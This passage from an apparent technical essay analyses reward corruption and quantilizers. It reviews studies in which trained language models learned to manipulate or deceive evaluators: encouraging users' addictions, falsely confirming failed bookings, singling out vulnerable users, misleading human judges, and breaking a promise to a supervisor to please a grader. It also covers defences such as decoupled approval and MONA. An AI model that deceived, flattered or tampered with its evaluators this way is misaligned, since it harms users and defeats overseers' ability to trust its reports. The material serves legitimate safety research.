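Everitt and colleagues tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, one corrupt tile with a reported value of 1 but a true value of 0, and empty tiles worth 0.1 each. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and each run lasted a million steps.

They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and with a softmax version that favours actions with higher estimates but does not always take the best. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last row is calculated, and shows what an agent would get by picking evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile:

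| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, where its reported reward averaged about 0.92. With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizer got a similar reported reward but far more true reward.

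Some of the difference between the columns follows from the ε/q limit. The corrupt tile makes up 4 per cent of the grid. With four goal tiles, five tiles have high reports, so the agent effectively uses q = 0.2 and should pick the corrupt tile 20 per cent of the time. With one goal tile, q falls to 0.08 and the chance rises to 50 per cent.

That does not explain the 0.049 at δ = 0.8, which means the agent settled on the goal tile in only about one run in 20. The threshold cannot explain it either, because all three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and so, by the agent's definition, admit exactly the same tiles. The program must have departed from that definition somehow, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain the result. Perhaps it compared imperfect estimates of the tiles' rewards, so that a high threshold often excluded the goal tile and left only the corrupt one.

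For one corrupt state in 25, the theorem's recommended δ is 0.8, which would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64 if at least half the states had a true reward of 0.5 or more. At most four tiles on this grid did, so the guarantee does not apply. With only one goal tile, a quantilizer with q fixed at 0.2 would still have kept the chance of selecting the corrupt tile at 20 per cent, but it would also have had to include three empty tiles, so its average true reward would have been only 0.24.

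The averages also hide large differences between runs. An agent that stays on one tile gets either about 0.9 or almost nothing, so an average of 0.765 means it succeeds in roughly 85 runs out of 100 and gets almost nothing in the rest.

### When corruption stands out

Under other assumptions, an agent can do better than choosing at random. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that two states a distance d apart differ in true value by at most d. They also assume that the reports of corrupt states break this rule more than those of honest states do. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and removes the worst first, until the remaining reports are consistent. It then gives each removed state the lowest value that its honest neighbours allow.

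The tests used small grids where true values rose steadily towards a goal worth 10, but a few distant tiles worth 6 were reported as worth 11. An agent that trusted the reports averaged a true reward of 48, out of a possible 64. With the correction, it reached 64, but needed about twice as many attempts as an agent that could see the true values.

The method depends on a measure of distance that suits the true values. It would not detect the error if an evaluator overrated a whole region of similar states by about the same amount, because the reports there would still change gradually. A quantilizer doesn't need such a measure, but it also doesn't identify which reports are wrong.

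### Corrupted comparisons

If an attacker reverses 1 per cent of the comparisons used to train a reward model, ε need not be 1 per cent, because each comparison influences the reports for many answers. The effects of the reversals may average out, or they may make the report false for every answer of a certain kind.

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees the whole set of comparisons and can alter a given share of them at will. Several agents learn together, each with its own preferences, and the aim is to find a set of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. If the data cover every relevant kind of behaviour well, the guaranteed limit on what an agent could still gain this way is nearly proportional to the corrupted share. If the data cover only one such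 set of policies and the ways a single agent could depart from it, the limit grows with the square root of that share.

Ignoring constants, corrupting 1 per cent of comparisons causes a loss of about 0.01 with good coverage and 0.1 with weaker coverage. Halving the corruption halves the loss in the first case but cuts it by less than a third in the second, where the loss grows with the square root of the corruption. The methods behind both guarantees take too long to run in practice. A faster method achieves the square-root rate for a weaker kind of agreement between the agents.

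Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied an agent that keeps learning from new comparisons and is judged by its average over the worst share α of outcomes. Over K attempts with C reversed comparisons, its regret grows in proportion to

√(K/α) + C/α

apart from constants that differ between the two terms and smaller factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, which becomes negligible per attempt as K grows. The cost of corruption also fades if C stays fixed. But if a constant share ε of comparisons is false, C equals εK, and the corruption term stays at ε/α per attempt however long the agent learns.

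Here α has the same role as q in a quantilizer. An average over the worst share α can give an outcome up to 1/α times its usual weight, so a small amount of corruption can change the average a lot. Judging an agent by its worst 5 per cent of outcomes multiplies the ordinary term by about 4.5, but the corruption term by 20. Ni and Lai's method gives less weight to comparisons where its reward estimate is uncertain, and under four kinds of attack this led to lower regret than weighting all comparisons equally.

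*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) finds that earlier work on training language models from a fixed set of comparisons mainly covered random noise and changes in the kind of data, and included little on attackers who reverse comparisons to produce a particular behaviour. Such an attacker will concentrate on the answers the agent is likely to select.

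Designers can respond by checking those answers more closely. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) analyses a KL-penalised agent whose designers use a limited number of trustworthy labels to correct an automated judge. It bounds the agent's regret using the judge's remaining error on the labelled answers and a factor for how well those answers cover the ones that training will favour. This factor can be very large if training favours answers that the designers rarely checked.

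## Reports that the agent's own actions change

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can enter a corrupt state but cannot create one. An agent that works for a human evaluator has more influence over its score, because it can deceive the evaluator about what it has done, flatter or pressure them, or tamper with the record of their verdict. The report then depends partly on the action's merits and partly on its effect on the evaluator, so a strategy can score highest because of that effect.

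### Scores before and after the action

A quantilizer ranks actions before it takes any of them, so it needs scores for things that have not happened yet. It can ask the evaluator to judge a description of each plan, or it can predict what the evaluator would report after the plan had run. The two rankings may be very different. Take three made-up plans for dealing with a leaking roof:

| Plan | Report before | Report after | True value |
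|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the broken tiles | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Apply a sealant that fails in heavy rain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Paint over the damp patch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the later report, the evaluator rates the sealant poorly because they have seen it leak, but rates the paint well because they see a clean ceiling. An agent that ranks plans by predicted later reports therefore counts the evaluator's mistake in the plan's favour. An evaluator who reads an honest description in advance will reject the paint, but may wrongly approve the sealant.

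Scoring an action before the agent takes it protects the evaluator from the action's effects but not from a misleading description of it. For a chatbot, the distinction between action and description almost disappears, because its answer is both the action and the evaluator's main evidence about it.

### The cap and repeated choices

Let μ be the probability that an action drawn from the base distribution γ manipulates the evaluator. A quantilizer picks such an action with probability at most

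min(1, μ/q)

The probability cap applies to manipulative actions as a group, however successful the manipulation is. If one in 10,000 of a careful person's actions is manipulative (μ = 0.0001), a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of manipulating the evaluator each time it chooses an action.

For a single choice, this is the same as the ε/q limit on fixed corruption. Later choices can differ because a manipulated evaluator may stay manipulated. Over 1,000 independent choices, the agent has up to a 63 per cent chance of taking at least one manipulative action, compared with 10 per cent for an imitator. If the first successful manipulation makes the evaluator rate everything the agent does generously, the corrupt share ε can jump from almost 0 to nearly 1, and a bound that the designers calculated beforehand no longer applies.

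### Compounding through retraining

Developers often train the next version of a model on the best outputs of the last one. If they also use the new model as the next base distribution, the cap starts again from a worse position. In the worst case, every manipulative action scores above the cut-off, and each round multiplies its share by 1/q:

share after t rounds ≤ min(1, μ/qᵗ)

With μ = 0.0001 and q = 0.1, this gives:

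| Round | Manipulative share of the base distribution | Largest share of the quantilizer's choices | Equivalent q on the original γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1% | 10% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0.0001 |

In every round, the agent makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under the current base distribution. But each round selects the top tenth of what the previous round selected, so by the fourth round the agent is selecting as strictly as a single quantilizer with q = 0.0001. A larger q only delays this, and with q = 0.5 the worst case reaches certainty after 14 rounds.

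The simplest remedy is to go back to the original γ every round, but this gives up any improvement in the base distribution. If fresh human actions make up half of each new base distribution, the worst case still grows about fivefold per round and reaches certainty in the sixth. To stop the exponential growth, the human share must be at least 1 − q, which is 90 per cent here. At 95 per cent, the manipulative share never exceeds 1.9μ in the base distribution or 0.19 per cent in the quantilizer's actions.

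### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested a procedure very close to repeated quantilizing. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they retrained the chatbot to favour the behaviour in the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the behaviour in the bottom sixteenth. An earlier version trained only on the top conversations and gave similar results, but was slower and less reliable. If that version had reproduced its selected conversations exactly, it would have been repeated quantilizing with q = 1/16, and a behaviour that began in one in 10,000 conversations could have appeared in all of them after four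 rounds.

The users came in four kinds:

- Some wanted encouragement in a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, and rated the chatbot highly for giving it.
- Some wanted to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed, and they could not see the error.
- Some were undecided about a risky action, and tended to give good ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead.
- Some asked political questions and liked to hear agreement.

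The original chatbot behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. Within a few rounds, it encouraged addictions, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

In the first of these settings, Williams and colleagues then made most users give good ratings only to good advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from notes about their character and to treat everyone else properly. It also learned to tell the two groups apart when they differed only in their favourite colour. In another version, half the users rewarded harm and the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could distinguish users only by the conversation itself. It behaved harmfully with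 75 per cent of the users who rewarded harm and 20 per cent of those who did not.

If designers measure μ as an average over all users, an agent that always manipulates the same 2 per cent of them has a rate of 2 per cent, which might look tolerable. A quantilizer's cap protects each user only if the agent ranks its possible replies to that user separately, starting from what a careful person would say to them. If the agent ranks whole policies for dealing with the public, the cap limits only the average and can leave a small group unprotected.

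Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the test scores. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it led to subtler steering in place of open lies.

The users were simulated and some of the situations were contrived, such as a booking tool that failed every time, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real chatbots manipulate people. It does show that manipulation can emerge from ordinary selection on approval, without anyone demonstrating it to the model.

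### Human evaluators and wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, the training score came either from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments or from one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the score depended on passing the two simplest of the available tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

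The researchers then paid 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, and ten students who could program, to judge the results, with a bonus for being right. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes per program. Correctness barely improved with training, but approval rose and people became worse at spotting mistakes:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
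|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions and programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Lack of effort by the programmers does not explain the change, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

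Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. Carroll had also worked on the experiment with simulated users. The three do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. In the question task, the reward models never saw the passage. The answering model saw only the beginning, which did not contain enough information to determine the answer for between 86 and 88 per cent of questions. A model can hardly learn to answer correctly under these conditions, so it can mainly learn to be persuasive. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

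They reran the training with the general reward model and a newer language model that could reason before answering. This time both models could see the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They had enough computing time to test only this one setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

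In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers defended withholding the passage from the reward model. They had done so to imitate people who lack the time to check a long document. They also pointed out that common training software shortens texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

The critics have the better case about standard practice, since a developer who noticed that the model had no access to the evidence would normally fix the problem. The table is still informative about the narrower case where neither the agent nor its training score has access to the facts. Training then selects mostly for answers that sound convincing, and the people who later judged the answers were convinced too, even with the passage in front of them. This may happen without any bug if developers train a model on questions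 that nobody has time to check.

### Deceptive inflation

Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and their co-authors analysed in 2024 what can go wrong when an evaluator sees only part of what happens. The evaluator in their analysis is honest and reasonable, and scores what the evaluator believes happened, given what was visible. The agent can still raise its score by changing what the evaluator sees.

For any policy, let O be the average amount by which reports overstate true value, and U the average amount by which they understate it. Then

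average report = average true value + O − U

If the policy with the highest average report has a lower true value than the policy with the highest average true value, O − U must be larger under the first policy, so O has risen or U has fallen. The researchers call it deceptive inflation when a policy earns better reports while O rises. They call it overjustification when lowering U also lowers true value, because the agent does worse work to make a good impression.

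A booking assistant whose tool fails a fifth of the time can illustrate both. A completed booking is worth 1 to the user, an admitted failure is worth 0.3 because the user can still book elsewhere, and a false confirmation is worth 0. For an honest assistant, the average report and the average true value are both 0.86. For one that always claims success, the average report is 1 but the average true value is 0.8, so O rises from 0 to 0.2.

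Overjustification can occur with a different assistant, one that always succeeds but whose users are suspicious when it works quietly and report only 0.8. If it makes them read a long account of every step, they believe it and report 0.9, which is also the true value because the reading wastes some of their time. U falls from 0.2 to 0, but the users are worse off because the true value has fallen from 1 to 0.9.

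A quantilizer limits the first problem. The overstatement of an action's value is never negative, so it can serve as the hidden cost in the original bound. The quantilizer's average overstatement is therefore at most O/q, where O is the average overstatement under γ. Quantilizing doesn't give similar protection against overjustification, because the agent may drop the quiet, useful actions altogether.

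If the designers know what the evaluator can see and how the evaluator reasons about the rest, they can sometimes work out the true values from the reports. Lang, Emmons and their co-authors proved that this is not always possible, because different sets of true values can lead to the same reports.

### Agents that act on beliefs about the evaluator

An agent can collect misleading reports without representing its evaluator, as the boat in the lagoon did. But a language model's training data includes a lot of text about how people train language models, and the model may learn to infer what the evaluator wants and produce that.

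Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the automated grader that scores the model's work prefers one thing and another party, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy should follow the supposed wishes of whichever party the model serves.

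They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
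|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted. The late version therefore did what the grader wanted even when this meant deceiving its supervisor. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, showed the same pattern. So did harmless choices of programming style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, although the trend was weak or uncertain in some sets.

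*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a simpler case. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. Stray text suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The method also picked out models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. When the researchers reversed the grader's supposed preferences, one model's rate of using the preferred style shifted by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before it learned to cheat. For another model, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

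The method worked less well on a model that the researchers had trained to please users. That model still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The trend during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. A more capable model might also notice that somebody had altered its beliefs.

μ may not be a fixed number, which is a concern for a designer who wants to use such a model as a base distribution. The late version would have broken a promise in 9 per cent of test runs if the test had convinced it that the grader rewarded honesty, and in 87 per cent if it had held a different belief about the grader. The designer could not tell from the quantilizer's rule that the base distribution had changed.

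### Searching for plans that fool the evaluator

Turner and Baker's objection, mentioned earlier in connection with the base distribution, applies to any design in which one part proposes plans and another grades them. If the first part searches only for plans that get high grades, its search includes plans that do so by fooling the grader. This can happen without physical tampering, because a large enough space of plans will contain some that the grader gets badly wrong, even if the grader is a mathematical function or a prediction of what a wise person would say after years of thought.

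One example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about what she would judge to be hard work. At first, the two versions of the son behave alike. Then the second notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unconsciously rates plans higher if they involve the gym. As he gets cleverer he finds more of these quirks, and eventually he may find an argument or a string of symbols that makes her judgement fail completely. The first version can make mistakes too, but he has no reason to look for flaws in his mother's judgement.

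Turner distinguishes building an agent whose aim is the grade itself, which he objects to, from using grades to train an agent. Grades given during training shape what the agent does, but it may end up caring about the task rather than the grades. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that developers may sometimes unintentionally produce an agent that aims for the grade.

People have raised several replies:

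- *The grader could improve along with the agent.* It is usually easier to judge a plan than to invent one, so a grader might stay ahead. Turner and Baker answer that this advantage disappears when the inventor knows how the judge works and designs plans to exploit it. Turner put the chance that nobody will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent agent at about 95 per cent.
- *Some graders cannot be fooled.* A grader could give 1 to a single fully specified plan and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this, and narrowed the claim to cases where people want a good plan that they could not have written down themselves.
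- *An agent that cares about the task can be fooled as well.* One reader imagined the hard-working boy asking a friend to perform brain surgery on him to improve his concentration. Turner agreed that he could make a terrible mistake, but said that he would not be searching for one.
- *The agent could search less.* Turner and Baker agree that the danger grows with the number of options. Someone who chooses between three research projects may reject the most promising one because they were in a bad mood when they considered it, but is unlikely to come across an option that defeats their judgement entirely. Turner also expected little trouble from an agent that seeks approval for each action from a small set.

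Quantilizers depend on the last reply. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 needs only about ten candidates from γ per choice, and if γ represents careful people, nobody designed those candidates to fool the evaluator. It will meet a deceptive plan about as often as people produce one by accident, and the cap limits how much selection can raise that rate. The argument applies again if γ is a model already optimised for the evaluator's approval, because each candidate is then the result of a search.

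### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Limited search makes the agent manipulate reports less often but does not remove its incentive to do so. Another approach is to collect feedback so that manipulating reports does not benefit the agent. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one such method, decoupled approval, in 2020. It is a form of decoupled feedback, in which a report about an action or state comes from a source that the action or state cannot influence.

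At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks the evaluator how good the second would be. It then makes the second action more or less likely according to the answer. If the first action tampers with the evaluator to raise its ratings, the second action receives the higher rating.

For example, an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever the evaluator reports next. It starts by choosing each half the time:

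| Method | Average report for working | Average report for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

With ordinary feedback, tampering looks far better than working. With decoupled approval, the agent is tampering during half of the reports about each action, so both averages rise by 5 and working still averages 1 more than tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, both averages rise by 10p and the difference is still 1.

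This holds for any number of actions. Let π(b) be the probability of asking about action b, and K the average amount that tampering adds. In the standard learning rule, tampering contributes K times the sum of the changes in π(b) over all actions b. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the changes sum to zero, and tampering has no average effect on what the agent learns.

The proof requires the false part of the report to be the same whichever action the agent asks about. If tampering instead sets every report to 10, the averages are 5.5 for working and 5 for tampering, so working keeps a smaller advantage. If tampering adds 20 to reports about tampering and nothing to reports about working, the averages are 1 for working and 10 for tampering, and the method fails. An agent could cause this by persuading the evaluator to approve of manipulation in general.

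Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent's feedback passed through blocks that it could move. Agents with ordinary feedback learned to interfere with the blocks, while those with decoupled approval learned to do the task.

The main drawback is that the evaluator has to judge actions whose results they will never see. In the roof example, they would approve the sealant. Tampering also adds noise, even when its average effect is zero. In the table above, the real difference between the actions is only 1, but reports about the same action differ by 10 depending on what the agent was doing at the time. The agent therefore needs many more reports to detect the real difference.

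### Approval in advance, one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deal with manipulation that takes several steps to pay off. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses each action for the sake of all the rewards that follow, so it can learn to spend one step weakening the evaluator and the next step benefiting. A MONA agent learns from each step separately, and its score for taking an action is

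(immediate reward) + (evaluator's approval)

The approval is the evaluator's estimate of how useful the action will be. The evaluator can take as long as they like and even commission research, but must not wait to see what happens.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on a programming problem in two steps. The model first wrote tests for the program, and the evaluator checked only whether those tests were correct. It then wrote the program and earned a reward if the program passed the tests. Suppose that correct tests always earn 1, and that the agent earns another 1 in the second step if its tests are trivial but 0.6 on average if they are thorough. An ordinary agent compares 2 with 1.6 and writes trivial tests. If the evaluator's approval is 0.1 for trivial tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, a MONA agent compares 1.1 with 1.8 in the first step and writes thorough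 tests.

This pattern held over ten training runs for each method. Agents given ordinary training earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Agents trained with MONA earned lower rewards and wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues found similar differences in a loan application task and in a small grid world where the agent could block the camera that recorded its work. Rough estimates of an action's future usefulness were often good enough. But when the approval depended on observed outcomes, the agent could again learn to manipulate over several steps.

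They also proved that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It does have an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, so a flattering or deceptive answer can still win approval if it works within a single step. This covers much of what Wen and colleagues studied. The designers also have to keep the steps short enough to judge. If a step is a year's work, the evaluator must again assess a long plan from its description.

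The drawback is that the agent cannot learn to prefer a strategy whose merits the evaluator fails to see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go-playing program AlphaGo made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent with those experts as evaluators would have learned to avoid it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because the risks from those systems are limited. They propose it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to follow.

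A quantilizer could rank its options at each step by advance approval. The agent would then gain nothing from preparing a later manipulation, and the cap would limit how often it used a deceptive argument that worked immediately. However, choosing step by step brings back the (1/q)ᵀ limit for a sequence of T steps, so a harmful sequence could still become far more common than under γ if the evaluator approved of every step in it.

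## Filtering and cross-checking reports

A quantilizer acts on a corrupted report with probability at most ε/q, so designers who halve ε can also halve q without raising this bound. A filter lowers ε by discarding or correcting doubtful reports before the agent ranks its actions. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that false reports cannot be identified from the reports alone, so every filter needs outside knowledge, even if it is only a guess about where the errors lie.

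### Discarding the highest scores

The simplest filter relies on false reports being the highest ones. The agent discards the top share t of the base distribution γ and draws from the next fraction q. In an earlier example, five of a thousand plans were worthless but had the highest possible report, 1. Setting t = 0.5 per cent discards exactly those five, which raises the average true value for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 from 0.90 to 0.95.

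An attacker who knows the rule can give the five plans a report of 0.98 instead. The agent then throws away the five best honest plans and keeps the worthless ones. Its average true value is 0.900, slightly less than the 0.905 it would get with no filter. Discarding more of the top reports doesn't help, because the attacker can lower the false reports to stay below the cutoff, so the worst case is still ε/q.

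Trimming is still reasonable against accidental faults, such as a sensor stuck at its maximum. If no reports are corrupted, cutting the top 0.5 per cent lowers the average by only about 0.005.

### Votes and trusted checks

The household robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower learns about the value of showering only while it is in the shower, so nothing ever contradicts the false report. Everitt and colleagues call such states "self-observing" and propose decoupled feedback for them, much like decoupled approval for actions. In each state, the agent sees a report about a randomly chosen state, or a blank if it can't observe that state from its current one. Under this scheme, a corrupt state is one where the agent may receive false reports about any state.

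Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt:

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | Possible true values (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | The same | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can be sure of the answer because any other pair of true values would make both states corrupt. The agent can rule out only (1, 0) with ordinary feedback, since either report could be the false one.

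Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true value of every state if, for each state, it can get reports from at least one place known to be safe, or from more than 2m places when at most m are corrupt. A report from a safe place is correct by assumption. Among 2m + 1 reports, at most m are false and the true ones all agree, so the majority is right. If m = 3, seven reports are enough, but six could split evenly.

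In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state is observed only from itself. A vote needs more than 2m observations, and a single observation is enough only if m is zero, so voting can't help when there is any corruption. The alternative condition would hold only if every state were safe.

When either condition holds for every state, the regret per step of the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true value falls to zero in the long run. The proof does not promise that this happens quickly. It uses an agent that wanders at random until every observable pair of states has come up, and the limit on the expected time is

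4 × D × A^(2D) × S³

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between. With 25 states, four actions and D = 5, this is about 330 billion steps. A more purposeful explorer could be far quicker.

Everitt and colleagues compare several sources of decoupled feedback. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen about showering, or go back to the laboratory for a careful evaluation. It could also learn from stories, which it can hear in many places and can describe almost any situation. Watching people is less dependable, because their behaviour in one place mostly gives information about places they can reach from there. In one example, an agent always misperceives a person's action in a certain room. The agent cannot tell from observations elsewhere whether the person likes the room or its own sensor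 is faulty there. If it thinks faults are unlikely, it stays in the wrong room permanently.

The theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives a report. This assumption fits faulty sensors better than mistaken people. An evaluator who wrongly believes that showers are good for robots will report this wherever the agent is, so a vote among the reports will confirm the mistake.

Shared errors limit how much a majority vote can reduce mistakes. Suppose five people judge whether plans are safe, and each is wrong about 10 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.9 per cent of plans. If half of each person's errors concern plans that mislead everyone, the majority is wrong about at least 5 per cent, and adding more people cannot bring it below 5 per cent. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the upper bound on the chance of a corrupted choice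 is about 9 per cent when errors are independent and at least 50 per cent when half are shared.

### When most raters are dishonest

A majority vote also fails if most raters collude. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) showed that a few trusted ratings can make up for this. In its model, n raters score N items whose true values lie between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable. The others may report anything, coordinate, and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. A curator wants to find the best fraction β of the items and can personally rate a small number of them.

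The curator's own ratings are essential if fewer than half the raters are reliable. If the reliable fraction α is 0.2, for example, the dishonest raters could form four groups, each of which copies the reliable raters' pattern of scores but shuffles which items get which scores. The curator would then see five equally large and equally consistent groups, and could not tell from their ratings alone which one was honest.

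The method has five steps:

1. The curator assigns each rater a random selection of items, about k on average and at most 2k.
2. After the raters have finished, the curator rates about k₀ items chosen at random.
3. An algorithm estimates which items each rater would place in the top fraction β.
4. The algorithm draws about 2 log(2/δ)/α raters at random and keeps the one whose estimated list does best on the curator's ratings. Here δ is the acceptable chance of failure.
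5. The estimated list may include some items only partly, so the algorithm rounds it at random to a definite set. It tries again if the set does much worse than the list on the curator's ratings.

The third step is difficult because two raters will rarely have scored the same items, so the algorithm cannot simply compare them. But reliable raters roughly agree about the ranking, so their complete lists would be almost identical, and the algorithm can use one rater's scores to fill the gaps in another's. It looks for the lists that best fit the ratings while limiting how many different patterns the table of lists can contain. The limit is on the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which must be at most (2/(αη)) × √(αβnN) for a chosen tolerance η.

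In the fourth step, each rater drawn is reliable with probability at least α. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the algorithm must compare about 53 lists.

The reliable raters must make independent errors, and they must tend to notice large differences in value. Formally, whenever one item is better than another,

difference in true value ≤ L × (difference in a reliable rater's average scores) + η₀

If every item is either good or bad and a reliable rater is right 60 per cent of the time, good items get an average score of 0.6 and bad ones 0.4, so L = 5 and η₀ = 0.

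When there are at least as many items as raters, the published theorem requires

k = O( (log³(2/δ) / (βα³η⁴)) × N/n )

k₀ = O( log(2/(αβηδ)) / (βη²) )

where O(…) leaves out constant factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true value of the chosen items is then at most (2L + 1)η + 2η₀ below that of the best possible set.

If there are as many items as raters, neither k nor k₀ grows with the size of the project, but the number of ratings required can still be enormous. With α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the curator must rate 1,000 items and each rater 12.5 million. Even with that many ratings, if L = 5, the limit on the loss is 1.1, which guarantees nothing when values lie between 0 and 1. Steinhardt and colleagues thought the raters' workload could probably be reduced, and suggested that about 1/(αβη²) ratings each might be enough, which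 is 5,000 in this example. The curator's workload is already close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

The result therefore proves what is possible in principle, but it covers a case where the ε/q limit is useless. If β = q and the items are actions drawn from γ, an agent that picks at random from the chosen set acts much like a quantilizer whose ranking can tolerate a dishonest majority.

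The curator rates random items only after everyone else has finished, so dishonest raters can't tell which items will be checked. With the common method of mixing in questions with known answers, they might recognise those questions and answer them correctly. The algorithm also limits every rater's list to the same length. Otherwise, a spammer could give half the items the highest score and the other half the lowest, and so gain more influence than an honest rater who rates only a tenth of the items highly.

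### Removing raters who disagree

Many projects have no curator and instead remove raters whose answers look unusual. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sets of ratings in which earlier checks had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 survey questions about their work.

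The researchers compared three ways of scoring raters and removed the lowest scorers first. The first was average agreement with other raters. The second, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how often each rater answers competently and how often they follow a spamming habit, such as always giving the same answer.

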